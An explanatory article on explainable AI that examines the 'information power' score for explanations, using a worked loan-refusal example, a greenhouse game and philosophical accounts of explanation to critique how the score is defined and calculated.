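# Information power of explanations: how much an explanation tells people about an AI system

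## Three kinds of information an explanation of an AI system can give

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that studies how to explain AI systems to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. These explanations are usually about a model, which is a procedure that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal. Developers mostly create models by fitting them to data. A modern model can contain millions of interlinked numbers, and even an expert who can inspect all of them may be unable to say why the model produced a given output. An XAI system is the part of an AI system, or a separate tool, that explains the model to people. It may use sentences, sets of rules, charts of weights or highlighted images.

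In 2023, Marco Matarese and colleagues gave the name "information power" to how much an explanation tells people about an AI system, and proposed a score for it. Their definition, which they repeat in *How informative is your XAI?* (2025), includes three kinds of information. General information is about how the model works across all its inputs, particular information is about why it gave one specific output, and counterfactual information is about the output it would give if the input were different. *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, a paper on diabetes prevention, instead follows a common usage in which "global" explanations represent a model's overall behaviour and "local" ones describe a single decision.

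### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a bank uses a small model to decide on loans. The model takes three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether income is high, whether debt is low, and whether there is a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot. It approves people with high income and low debt, and people with low income and a guarantor, and rejects everyone else. Ana has low income, low debt and no guarantor, so the model rejects her.

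The bank could give Ana the whole rule, as just stated. It could instead write "refused because income is low and there is no guarantor" or "with a guarantor you would have been approved". All three explanations are true. Three yes/no facts make eight possible applicants. For each explanation, the table shows the applicants for whom Ana could work out the model's decision if she had only that explanation and took it literally.

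| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision | Known from the whole rule | Known from the stated reason | Known from the guarantor sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Yes | Approve | Yes | No | No |
| High | Low | No | Approve | Yes | No | No |
| High | High | Yes | Refuse | Yes | No | No |
| High | High | No | Refuse | Yes | No | No |
| Low | Low | Yes | Approve | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low | Low | No (Ana) | Refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
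| Low | High | Yes | Approve | Yes | No | No |
| Low | High | No | Refuse | Yes | Yes | No |

The whole rule is general information. Ana can use it to work out why the model refused her, see that either a guarantor or a high income would have changed the result, and predict the decision for anyone else. She has to work these things out herself, which is easy if the rule uses three facts but practically impossible if it uses three hundred. She still does not know what income the bank counts as high, whether it recorded her details correctly, or why it chose this rule.

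The stated reason is particular information. Ana learns which facts were enough for the refusal, and therefore that her debt didn't affect it, since the model would also refuse someone with her income, no guarantor and high debt. She still can't tell how to get approved. The same reason would be true of a stricter model that approved only people with both a high income and a guarantor, and under that model finding a guarantor would not be enough.

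The guarantor sentence is counterfactual information. Ana learns from it that a guarantor would have changed the decision, but not whether a better-paid job would have changed it too. She might also generalise too far and advise a friend with high income and high debt to find a guarantor. That advice would be useless, because the model refuses the friend with or without one.

### What people learn, and what they could have guessed

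To judge how much an explanation conveyed, researchers usually look at its effect on the reader's mental model, the picture of how a system works that the reader uses to predict its behavior. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) adopt a distinction between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, and can apply this to other circuits. After reading the guarantor sentence, Ana has something like a functional model, because she knows one change that works. *How informative is your XAI?* is based on the assumption that the accuracy of users' mental models reflects the quality of the explanations they received.

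However, people already have mental models before they read an explanation. Someone who knows nothing about this bank, and guesses that it approves anyone with at least two of the three points in their favour, gets six of the eight applicants right. The two mistakes are the applicants with high debt and a guarantor, because the model oddly approves the one with low income and refuses the one with high income. If a researcher reported that readers of an explanation predicted seven of the eight decisions, the result would sound impressive, but the explanation might have added only one correct prediction.

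For this reason, good experiments include a control group that does the same task and takes the same test without the explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such studies, calls this baseline especially important when it is unclear whether explanations affect the measured outcome.

### What the common methods offer

A rule list is a model made of if-then statements, which the reader goes through in order until one applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no for everyone else. The list is the model, so it gives the reader general information. The bank's rule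 could also be written as a rule list.

Most models are too complicated to print, so developers often use feature weights, numbers that show how much each fact counted for or against one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for this called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights are particular information because they describe the model near one case. As the paper points out, a feature that matters there may not matter overall.

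*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes the model's actual output minus its average output and divides the difference among the facts. The effect of learning a fact can depend on which facts are already known, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the facts could be learned. If an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and the eight applicants are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Ana's output is 0, so SHAP divides −0.5 among the facts about her.

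Take her missing guarantor. There are six possible orders:

- In two of them this fact comes first, and lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.25.
- In one it follows only her income, and the drop is from 0.5 to 0.
- In one it follows only her debt, and the drop is from 0.75 to 0.5.
- In two it comes last, and the drop is from 0.5 to 0.

The average is −0.375. The same procedure gives −0.25 for low income and +0.125 for low debt. Ana would learn from these weights that the missing guarantor counted most against her, but not that either a higher income or a guarantor alone would have changed the decision. She might also suppose that her low debt had helped, although it made no difference given her income and lack of a guarantor.

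*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual examples as a form of explanation. In its example, which is also about a loan, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the same person with £45,000. One decision can have several counterfactuals, since more than one change may alter the result. Wachter and colleagues note that a varied set often helps more than the single smallest change. For Ana, a varied set would include both the guarantor and the higher income.

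### Who needs which information

A developer wants to know whether the model will go wrong on untested inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, an accident of the data that would not hold elsewhere. One explanation was enough to reveal the problem here, but a developer cannot count on that. Ana's stated reason and her guarantor sentence would not lead the bank's developer to suspect that, among people with high debt and a guarantor, the model rejects the better paid, but the developer could quickly find this out by reading the whole rule.

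Wachter and colleagues list three aims an explanation can serve for someone refused a loan: understanding the decision, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a different result. Ana can understand the decision from the stated reason and learn what to change from the guarantor sentence. Contesting the decision is harder. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, describes a man whom Bank of America refused a credit card even though his credit score was 820 out of 850. The bank's letter mentioned a second score from another company, and when he asked that company how it had calculated the score, he got no satisfactory answer. Leben argues that an explanation is useful to such people when it gives evidence of whether the decision was fair, and that this takes two sorts of counterfactual: changes within the person's control that would have brought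 approval, and changes to irrelevant traits, such as group membership, that would not. The guarantor sentence supplies the first sort, provided Ana can find a guarantor. For the second, she would need the whole rule, or at least a list of the facts the model uses.

An overseer, such as a regulator, a court or a journalist, has to judge how the model treats everyone. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica suspected it of racial bias in 2016, but the model was secret, and Angelino and colleagues note that nobody outside the company could determine the cause or extent of any bias. The rule lists they built were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. At least in that case, a simple, public model could have given an overseer general information with almost no loss of accuracy.

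### Explanations that persuade without informing

None of these people can safely judge an explanation by whether it sounds satisfying. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 1970s experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copy machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which contains no information.

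Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. One group of ten read real explanations, another read empty ones ("We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and a control group read none. Both groups that read explanations gave higher trust ratings than the control group. The app also recommended a salad for a user who, as the participants knew, disliked salad. Four people in each explanation group chose the salad, and nobody in the control group did. With only thirty participants, the study is weak evidence. The effect may also be limited. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) notes that in the copy-machine research, empty reasons stopped working once the stakes rose, while informative ones kept some effect. Ana's stakes are high, so she might notice that "your application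 did not meet the model's criteria" is compatible with any rule.

She would have more trouble with an explanation that has content but is wrong. A letter that gave her short credit history as the reason would sound reasonable, but the model never receives her credit history. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem for language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so that an explanation may convince its reader without reflecting what influenced the output.

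Two experiments from 2026 measured how such texts affect people's judgement. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people exam problems too hard for them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while those who also read an argument for each answer accepted 66.0%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". That is a little stronger than their figures support, because the share of correct judgements also rose, from 53.8% to 58.3%, though with 25 people in a group a gain of that size could easily be chance. Participants who read arguments both for and against each answer accepted no more answers than those who saw only the answers, and judged 60.4% correctly.

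*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger experiment. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results with the help of an AI prediction. The AI's prediction appeared either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

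That is not always true. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. The explanations may have helped because readers could check the arguments against the puzzles. Even so, when the prediction was wrong, fewer than half of the participants' answers were correct.

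## The Information Power score and how it is calculated

The score comes from research on robots that explain their advice. Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023) proposed it at a workshop on human-robot interaction, in *How much informative is your XAI?*. The journal article *How informative is your XAI?* (January 2025), with Katharina Rohlfing as a fourth author, gives a fuller account. Capitalized, "Information Power" (IP) refers to this score, not the general idea.

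### The complaint about indirect measures

Researchers usually judge an explanation by whether people liked it, whether it persuaded them, or how well the person and the AI did together on a task. All of these can improve while people learn nothing. A novice who copies every suggestion of a good model will do well without knowing why any suggestion was right, and in Eiband and colleagues' experiment with the meal app, even empty explanations raised trust. *How informative is your XAI?* adds that such results depend so much on the application that researchers can hardly compare explanations across contexts. Daly, Stumpf and Teso's report on a research seminar also lists consistent and reliable metrics among the things still to be developed.

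The list of indirect measures oddly includes how well users can predict the AI's decisions. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) counts this among the ways to measure a person's mental model, and the IP assessment itself includes questions about what the AI would do. IP is also indirect, since it uses people's test results to estimate what an explanation conveyed.

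That inference rests on an assumption from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which proposes "by hypothesis" that good explanations lead to good mental models, which in turn lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Matarese and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, from an accurate mental model back to a good explanation. This is riskier because an accurate mental model can have other causes, such as prior knowledge of the subject. The assessment therefore admits only novices, on the argument that if they knew nothing at the start, whatever they know at the end came from interacting with the system.

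### The assessment step by step

The assessment needs a task with definite rules that people can learn by doing. The study used a simulated nuclear power plant, but a smaller, invented example is easier to follow. Suppose players run a greenhouse on a computer screen and try to grow as many tomatoes as possible by opening vents, watering and switching lamps. An AI model that plays well gives advice only when a player asks, and it cannot act itself. Players can ask it what it would do now, and then why, and it might answer "open the vents, because the temperature is above 30 degrees".

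The researcher then takes six steps:

1. Count the rules and decide how to tell whether someone has learned them. The greenhouse has four rules about temperature, two about water and two about light.
2. Give each rule or feature a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Let novices play with the model's help while they try to work out how everything functions.
4. Take the help away and ask them to play as well as they can.
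5. Test what they know.
6. Average the results over all users.

The 2023 version had only four steps: counting, weighting, measuring each user and averaging. The separate steps for unaided play and testing make clear that participants must show what they remember and cannot pass by asking the model again.

In the doctoral thesis *XAI in HRI*, Matarese (2023) applied the method using one multiple-choice question for each rule and counted a perfect test as an IP of 1. Researchers can also record how satisfied people were, how many questions they asked and how well they played. The journal article lists the final game score among the measures needed to compute IP, although the formula does not include it.

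### The formula and a worked example

For one user, the score is:

IPᵢ(m) = aₘ × Σⱼ γⱼ × (rules about feature j that user i learned ÷ all rules about feature j)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the AI model and i is the user.
- j stands for a feature, such as temperature. There are k features, and Σⱼ means adding up the results for all of them.
- γⱼ (gamma) is the informative weight of feature j, a number from 0 to 1.
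- aₘ is the accuracy of the model, also from 0 to 1.

The model's score, IP(m), is the average of IPᵢ(m) over all users who took part. It can reach 1 only if the model is perfectly accurate and every user learns every rule.

Suppose the greenhouse model has an accuracy of 0.9 and each of the three features has a weight of one third. Users A and B play with the model's help. User C plays alone for the same time and takes the same test.

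| Feature | Rules | Learned by A | Learned by B | Learned by C (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Light | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted share | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| IP (share × 0.9) | | 0.675 | 0.45 | none |

For A, the shares are 3/4, 1/2 and 2/2. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.675. For B, the shares are 2/4, 2/2 and 0/2. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.45. The model's IP is the average of these two results, (0.675 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.5625.

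C has no IP because C had no model to learn from. C's share of the rules is 0.667, while A and B average 0.625 before the accuracy factor lowers it. The IP of 0.5625 doesn't show that the person without explanations learned slightly more than the people who had them.

### Two ways to set the weights

The weights are meant to reflect how hard each rule is to understand. Some rules are obvious after a minute of play and others are well hidden, so a system that helps people find the hidden ones arguably deserves more credit. *How informative is your XAI?* uses equal weights, but it also gives the option of basing them on how often users had to interact with the system to understand each feature. The plan in the workshop paper was to use interactions.

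The 2025 article defines equal weights in two ways. In its list of steps, each rule gets a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of rules. In the formula a few lines later, k is the number of features and each weight belongs to a feature. These definitions give different scores whenever features have different numbers of rules. In the greenhouse example, a temperature rule is worth 1/12 and a water rule 1/6 if features are weighted equally, but each is worth 1/8 if rules are weighted equally.

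Suppose the researcher uses interactions instead, and 50% of the players' questions were about temperature, 30% about water and 20% about light. The table compares the shares under all three schemes and leaves out accuracy.

| Weights | A and B on average | C (alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each feature | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Equal for each rule | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| By number of questions | 0.6375 | 0.6 |

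What each person in the example learned is the same in all three rows, yet C is ahead in the first, level in the second and behind in the third. These gaps are small, but gaps between two explanation methods may be small too, so a researcher should fix the weights before seeing the results and say which scheme they used. In the thesis, the weights are described as belonging to features, but when Matarese applied the method, he weighted all the rules equally and set the model's accuracy at 1. With one question per rule, IP then equals the share of correct answers on the test.

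Another problem with weights based on interactions is that they depend on the explanations under study. The journal article suggests that when a user asks why, the researcher can assume the question was about the feature the explanation mentioned. But different XAI systems mention different features. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing what to mention. Among participants who used a computer assistant, temperature was the topic of 22% of explanations under one and 7% under the other. If the researcher calculated the weights separately for each group, temperature would matter about three times as much in one score as in the other, even though the task and its rules were the same. Calculating the weights once, from a separate group of users, would avoid this.

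### The three kinds of information become one number

The definition of information power covers general, particular and counterfactual information, but the formula adds up features without separating the three. The meaning of a score of 0.6 therefore depends on which questions the researcher wrote. If they all have the form "what would the model do if the greenhouse were hotter?", the score reflects counterfactual information. If they ask about the reasons for choices that came up during play, it reflects particular information. If the test mixes the two, nobody can tell from the score alone how much of each it reflects.

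Matarese and colleagues recommend measuring performance, understanding of the rules and the ability to generalise, and testing generalisation with what-if questions about the agent's decisions. Anyone who repeats the assessment needs at least one measure of understanding and at least one of generalisation. A researcher with several measures of understanding has to combine them into one, but the article doesn't specify how. The researcher could instead report a separate score for each kind of understanding, though that would be a different measure from the one in the formula.

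The article also describes information power as depending on the quantity, correctness and timing of information. The formula has no term for timing either, so a player who understood the vents after five minutes gets the same credit as one who needed half an hour.

### Rules of the world and rules of the model

Participants in an IP assessment have to find out the goal of the task, facts about the environment (such as that opening a greenhouse's vents dries out the soil) and facts about the model (such as that it opens the vents above 30 degrees). The formula doesn't distinguish facts about the environment from facts about the model. The definition of k also changed between the two versions of the method, from the number of the model's features to the number of the environment's features.

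*Put it to the Test*, a set of slides by Boge and Mosig on explanation in XAI, contrasts two views of what XAI is for. On the narrow view, it explains a model and its outputs. On the broad view, it may also explain things connected with the model, such as the structure of the data, so an explanation can be informative without showing how the model works inside. Learning about the greenhouse is fine on the broad view, and a player who wants more tomatoes may prefer it, but information power is defined by what people learn about the model.

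Matarese and colleagues assume that if an AI can master a task, its actions must reflect the task's rules. This is reasonable, since a model that keeps tomatoes alive must act on the fact that heat kills them. But someone who knows the greenhouse doesn't necessarily know the model. One model might open the vents at 30 degrees and another might dim the lamps at 28, and both could do equally well. A player who had learned every rule of the greenhouse by trial and error could not tell which model was giving the advice. Models also learn habits that the task doesn't require. Matarese and colleagues trained theirs with a reward that favoured actions that changed something in the plant, so a person could understand the plant and still be surprised by the model's choices.

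The multiple-choice questions that Matarese describes in the thesis covered the goals and rules of the task, the purposes of the plant's rods, and the effects of actions in particular situations. A high IP on such a test would mainly show that people understood the power plant. An open question asked participants to describe how the agent worked, but the score did not include it.

This matters most to people who must judge a model. The bank's developer needs to find the oddity in this model's rule, which knowledge of lending would not reveal.

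### What people would have learned anyway

Admitting only novices rules out prior knowledge as the source of what participants know at the end, but they could still have learned it by playing rather than from the explanations. A participant who opens the vents and watches the temperature fall, for example, has learned a rule without any explanation. Neither the six steps nor the article's list of requirements for repeating the assessment includes a control group, although the list does include two or more approaches to compare.

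The missing control group does less harm when researchers test two XAI systems on the same task and model with comparable participants. Both scores then include whatever people learn by playing, and subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it. So IP can indicate which system taught people more, but not whether either taught them anything. It also cannot support the comparisons across contexts that it was intended for, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent in a confusing task and worthless in one that people work out for themselves.

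What a score means can depend heavily on the baseline. In a counterfactual reasoning experiment in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people got 69.4% of the test items right with LIME explanations, 41.4% with SHAP explanations and 48.6% with no explanation. There was therefore no sign that SHAP helped, though without the baseline it might have seemed to help, only less than LIME. With 20 people per group, SHAP's shortfall against the baseline may be due to chance.

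*Let people fail!*, by the same researchers who proposed IP, included such a group. Its participants taught themselves and did better on the final test than most of the groups with an AI assistant. The IP score does not include this comparison, and because it cannot fall below 0, it cannot show that an explanation left people worse off. In the greenhouse, subtracting C's share from the average of A and B gives −0.042, which at least has the right sign.

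A control condition can sometimes use the same predictor instead of a second group. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in which a predictor sees a question, the model's answer, and a changed version of the question, then predicts the model's new answer. The predictor does this first without the explanation and then with it. Everything else stays the same, so the researchers can attribute an improvement to the explanation. This would be harder in the greenhouse, where a player who worked out a rule alone in the first round can't forget it before the second.

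### Good explanations of weak models

The journal article's formula includes the model's accuracy as a factor to account for the quality of its suggestions, so "better models cause higher IP". Suppose a second greenhouse model has an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.9, but its explanations are just as faithful and users learn the same share of the rules, 0.625. Its IP is 0.375 instead of 0.5625. Even if every user learned every rule, the score could not exceed 0.6.

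For someone deciding whether to use the second model, its explanations may be more valuable than the first model's, since they could reveal what it does wrong. But the formula scores them lower, and a company could raise its IP by improving the model without changing the explanations.

The accuracy factor is hard to justify, whether the score counts rules of the model or rules of the greenhouse. A model's accuracy is irrelevant to how well people have learned the model's own rules. A weak model will mislead people about the greenhouse, but they will then learn fewer correct rules, which already lowers the fraction in the formula, so multiplying by accuracy penalises the same fault twice. It is also unclear what accuracy means for a model that gives advice in a game, where several moves may be equally good. The question didn't arise in the paper's application, where the factor was set at 1.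 Accuracy could be reported separately from the score without losing any information.

### False beliefs and lucky guesses

User D has learned the same rules as user A but also falsely believes that the model never waters at night. Both score 0.675, even though D will make worse predictions, because the formula counts only what people have got right. Ana's friend who looks in vain for a guarantor has a similar false belief, which came from a true explanation.

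*How to Answer Why* (2020) distinguishes three ways in which a person's mental model can differ from the real system: it can lack relevant elements, include irrelevant ones, or connect the right elements wrongly. Missing elements lower the IP score, while irrelevant ones do not affect it. A wrong connection counts, at most, as one more rule not learned, although a player who thinks that opening the vents raises the temperature is worse off than a player who has no idea what opening them does. *How informative is your XAI?* allows open questions in the test, which could reveal false beliefs, but the formula has no term for them.

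Multiple-choice questions add an error in the other direction. The test in Matarese's thesis had four possible answers per question, so someone who knew nothing and guessed every answer would get about a quarter right and have an IP of about 0.25. Someone who knew exactly half of the rules and guessed the rest would average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. That is the same share as A and B together, but on such a test it would be wrong to conclude that people had learned five of the eight rules. Guessing affects all groups, so it has little effect on comparisons between them, but it makes the score misleading as an amount of information.

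### Where the assessment can be used

Of the several limits Matarese and colleagues describe, they consider the most important to be that users must be able to interact with the system and learn both what it would do and why. The score can't be used for Ana's refusal letter, since she can't ask it anything. For such cases they recommend the Degree of Explainability, which measures the information an XAI system offers and doesn't require users to take part.

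The paper also requires the model to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, because the rules have to be well defined. Taken literally, this excludes most chatbots, which normally choose their words partly at random. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since "Above 30 degrees, the model opens the vents four times out of five" is a well-defined rule that people could learn. A more serious obstacle is that the researcher needs a complete list of the rules before the test begins. Such a list was available for the paper's model because it was a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions that anyone can read. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, and producing one would mean having already solved the problem that explanations are supposed to help with.

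Explanations that are not rules, such as the weights from LIME and SHAP, can still be evaluated, according to the article. Researchers would measure how well people infer the rules from them, compared with more explicit explanations. This seems workable in a simulated plant or greenhouse, and it would be informative because researchers could use the same test for a list of weights and an if-then sentence.

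The restriction to novices is looser. The paper suggests that researchers can work around it by measuring participants' prior knowledge and grouping them by it. It also acknowledges that the method ignores differences in difficulty between actions, and that users may have experience with some features but not others. Unequal weights could partly correct for this, but a single set can't be right for both a gardener and someone who has never grown a plant.

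### The comparison with other methods

*How informative is your XAI?* compares IP with thirteen other ways of assessing explanations on eight requirements. By the paper's count, only IP meets all eight. The table lists the requirements and how many of the other thirteen methods meet each.

| Requirement | Meaning | Others that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Users make decisions that can be right or wrong | 3 |
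| Human–AI collaboration | Users can benefit from the AI's expertise | 3 |
| Model-agnostic | It works for all or most AI models and XAI techniques | 4 |
| Objective | It includes objective variables | 10 |
| Subjective | It includes subjective variables | 3 |
| Quantitative | It gives quantitative measures | 10 |
| Qualitative | It gives qualitative measures | 3 |
| Human-in-the-loop | It relies strongly on studies with users | 4 |

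The article selects its requirements because they were decisive for its own approach, so IP's perfect result is no surprise. Some of IP's marks are also generous. It counts as model-agnostic, although a few paragraphs later the article rules out non-deterministic systems and those that can't answer "what" and "why" questions. It counts as subjective and qualitative because of optional extras, such as satisfaction questionnaires and open questions, which need not affect the score.

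According to the table, IP is the only method that is objective, quantitative and based on studies with people, a combination it was designed to provide. Six of the thirteen methods, for example, are objective and quantitative but work on images, texts or rules without any human reader.

However, the gap depends on two doubtful entries. The table lists *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) as having no objective variables, but the study timed participants and recorded how often they were right. Participants read rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, a subject nobody could already know about. They then predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or worked out whether a change in the circumstances would make it right or wrong. The table has the same entry for *Evaluating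 XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which studied advice for people with diabetes and looked at task performance as well as understanding.

With those entries corrected, IP is no longer unique, but it still differs from the method of Lage and colleagues in one important way. Their participants could see the rules while answering, so the results show how easily people can use an explanation, whereas IP measures what people still know after the explanation is taken away.

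## How far the three kinds can be separated

Reporting a separate score for each kind of information makes sense only if the kinds differ. Ana's three explanations seem different, since she can do different things with the whole rule, the stated reason and the guarantor sentence. But anyone who has the whole rule can work out the other two, so all three may be larger and smaller portions of the same information. Philosophers of science debated this long before XAI existed, and several of them describe explanations as portions of a single whole.

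### One ideal text, partly told

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an ideal explanatory text for every event, containing all its causes, the laws that connect them to the event and a full account of the mechanisms. Nobody could write such a text, which might be infinitely long, but explanations can be judged against it. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it helps someone who doesn't know the text answer questions about it correctly. Someone who says that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium supplies one central line of the text, and a physics textbook supplies many more.

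On this view, Ana's three explanations are all excerpts from her ideal text. Even the whole rule is an excerpt, because the ideal text would also cover how the developers fitted the model and why it treats people with high debt oddly.

Railton gives two principles for comparing excerpts. A statement that implies another carries at least as much information, and two statements together carry the sum of their information minus any overlap. He admits that he has no adequate theory of this sort of information. On his account, even someone who says only that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long has, strictly speaking, explained something. Railton accepts this but ranks such a statement at the very bottom of the scale. A researcher who writes a test has to be stricter and decide which questions about the text are worth asking.

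### What follows from what in the loan model

By the first principle, the whole rule is the most informative of Ana's explanations. It implies every combination of facts that is enough for a refusal or an approval, and every change that would reverse a decision. Neither shorter explanation implies the rule. Each determines two of the eight decisions, and together they determine three, because both cover Ana's own refusal. This overlap can also be measured in bits.

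The two shorter explanations also imply parts of each other. If low income and no guarantor were enough for the refusal, the model would also have refused Ana if her debt had been high. That is a counterfactual, though not one she can use to get a loan. She can also infer that she can't be approved unless her income changes or she gets a guarantor. The guarantor sentence, in turn, implies that every set of facts that was enough to refuse her includes the missing guarantor, because otherwise the model would have refused her even with a guarantor.

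With enough reasons or enough counterfactuals, the difference disappears. Either column of this table is sufficient to work out all eight decisions:

| Four sufficient reasons | Four counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| High income and low debt are enough for approval | Low income, low debt, no guarantor: refusal, but approval with a guarantor |
| Low income and a guarantor are enough for approval | Low income, high debt, no guarantor: refusal, but approval with a guarantor |
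| Low income and no guarantor are enough for refusal | High income, high debt, no guarantor: refusal, but approval with low debt |
| High income and high debt are enough for refusal | High income, high debt, guarantor: refusal, but approval with low debt |

For this model, the three kinds are the same once complete, but they differ in what a person learns from the first sentence or two. In a model with three hundred facts, nobody gets far beyond the first sentences, so this difference matters a lot in practice.

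A single counterfactual can sometimes reveal something general. Suppose that Ana's friend Ben, who has a high income and high debt, finds a guarantor. The model still refuses him, but it would have approved him with a lower income. Ben can't derive the model's rule from this fact, but he can use it as a counterexample to refute the general claim that a higher income never hurts an applicant. A journalist who saw his letter would have good reason to investigate the whole model.

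### General and particular as a matter of degree

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis (1986) holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash, whose history includes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, along with the causes of each. To explain a kind of event is to say what the histories of such events have in common. Explaining why struck matches light is therefore not very different from explaining why a particular match lit, because both involve friction, heat and oxygen. Some explanations fall between the two, such as those about what happens "quite often" or in most cases under local conditions.

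Ana's stated reason lies in between, because it is about her but applies equally to anyone else with a low income and no guarantor. A quarter of the possible applicants fit that description.

However, a causal history shows which facts a program used to reach a decision, and a table of decisions does not. Take a third applicant, Carla, who has low income, high debt and no guarantor. Low income with no guarantor is enough for the bank to refuse her, and so is high debt with no guarantor. Suppose one programmer writes the bank's rule so that it checks income first and then, if income is low, checks for a guarantor. This program refuses Carla without checking her debt. Another programmer writes the rule so that it checks debt first and then, if debt is high, checks for a guarantor. This program refuses her without checking her income. The two programs refuse Carla for different reasons, even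 though they agree on all eight applicants and every counterfactual about their inputs and outputs is the same.

Carla's case is the best argument for treating particular information as a separate kind, because someone could know every decision the model would ever make and still not know which facts led to its decision about her. The problem doesn't arise for Ana, because only one minimal set of facts is enough to refuse her.

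### One explanation with three parts

The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. In the version that Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, set out, an explanation states the values of some variables, a generalisation that connects them to an outcome, and the outcome. The generalisation has to stay true under at least some interventions, which are changes to a variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. Their example is a formula for a plant's height:

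height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

A rule that predicts a plant's height from the total water it gets is nothing like a law of nature, and it fails if a gardener pours on all the water on the last day of the season. It still explains a little, because a gardener can use it to estimate how tall the plant would have been with more water.

Ana's refusal fits this form. She has a low income, low debt and no guarantor, and the model follows the bank's rule, so it refuses her. This one explanation contains all three kinds of information. The rule is general, her facts and how they lead to the refusal are particular, and the results the rule would give if her facts were different are counterfactual.

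Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish between a generalisation that holds for other objects and one that holds for other possible states of the same object. They argue that only the second sort of generality makes an explanation deep. With plants the two can come apart, since a formula may describe how one plant would respond to more water but be wrong about the plant next to it. With the loan model they can't. The model receives only three facts, so Ana with a guarantor and a stranger with the same three facts are the same input. General and counterfactual knowledge are therefore much harder to separate for a deterministic model than for a plant. (What would happen if Ana really changed her life is another matter. A better-paid job in an expensive city might raise her debt as well as her income.)

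This idea of depth suggests how to compare explanations of AI models. A good generalisation is accurate, covers many changes and describes them at a useful level of detail. "Income is low" covers more cases than "income is £21,400". A list of every possible input with its output would be perfectly accurate, but people would have to find the pattern themselves. Some explanations apply to more than one model. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" because of an accident in its training data, and developers can use the same explanation for many other models with strange behaviour.

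These merits can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward write that "explanatory depth is not one-dimensional" and note that a deeper theory of plant growth may predict a plant's height less accurately than a simple formula. Likewise, a short, approximate rule may teach people more about a model than a long, exact one.

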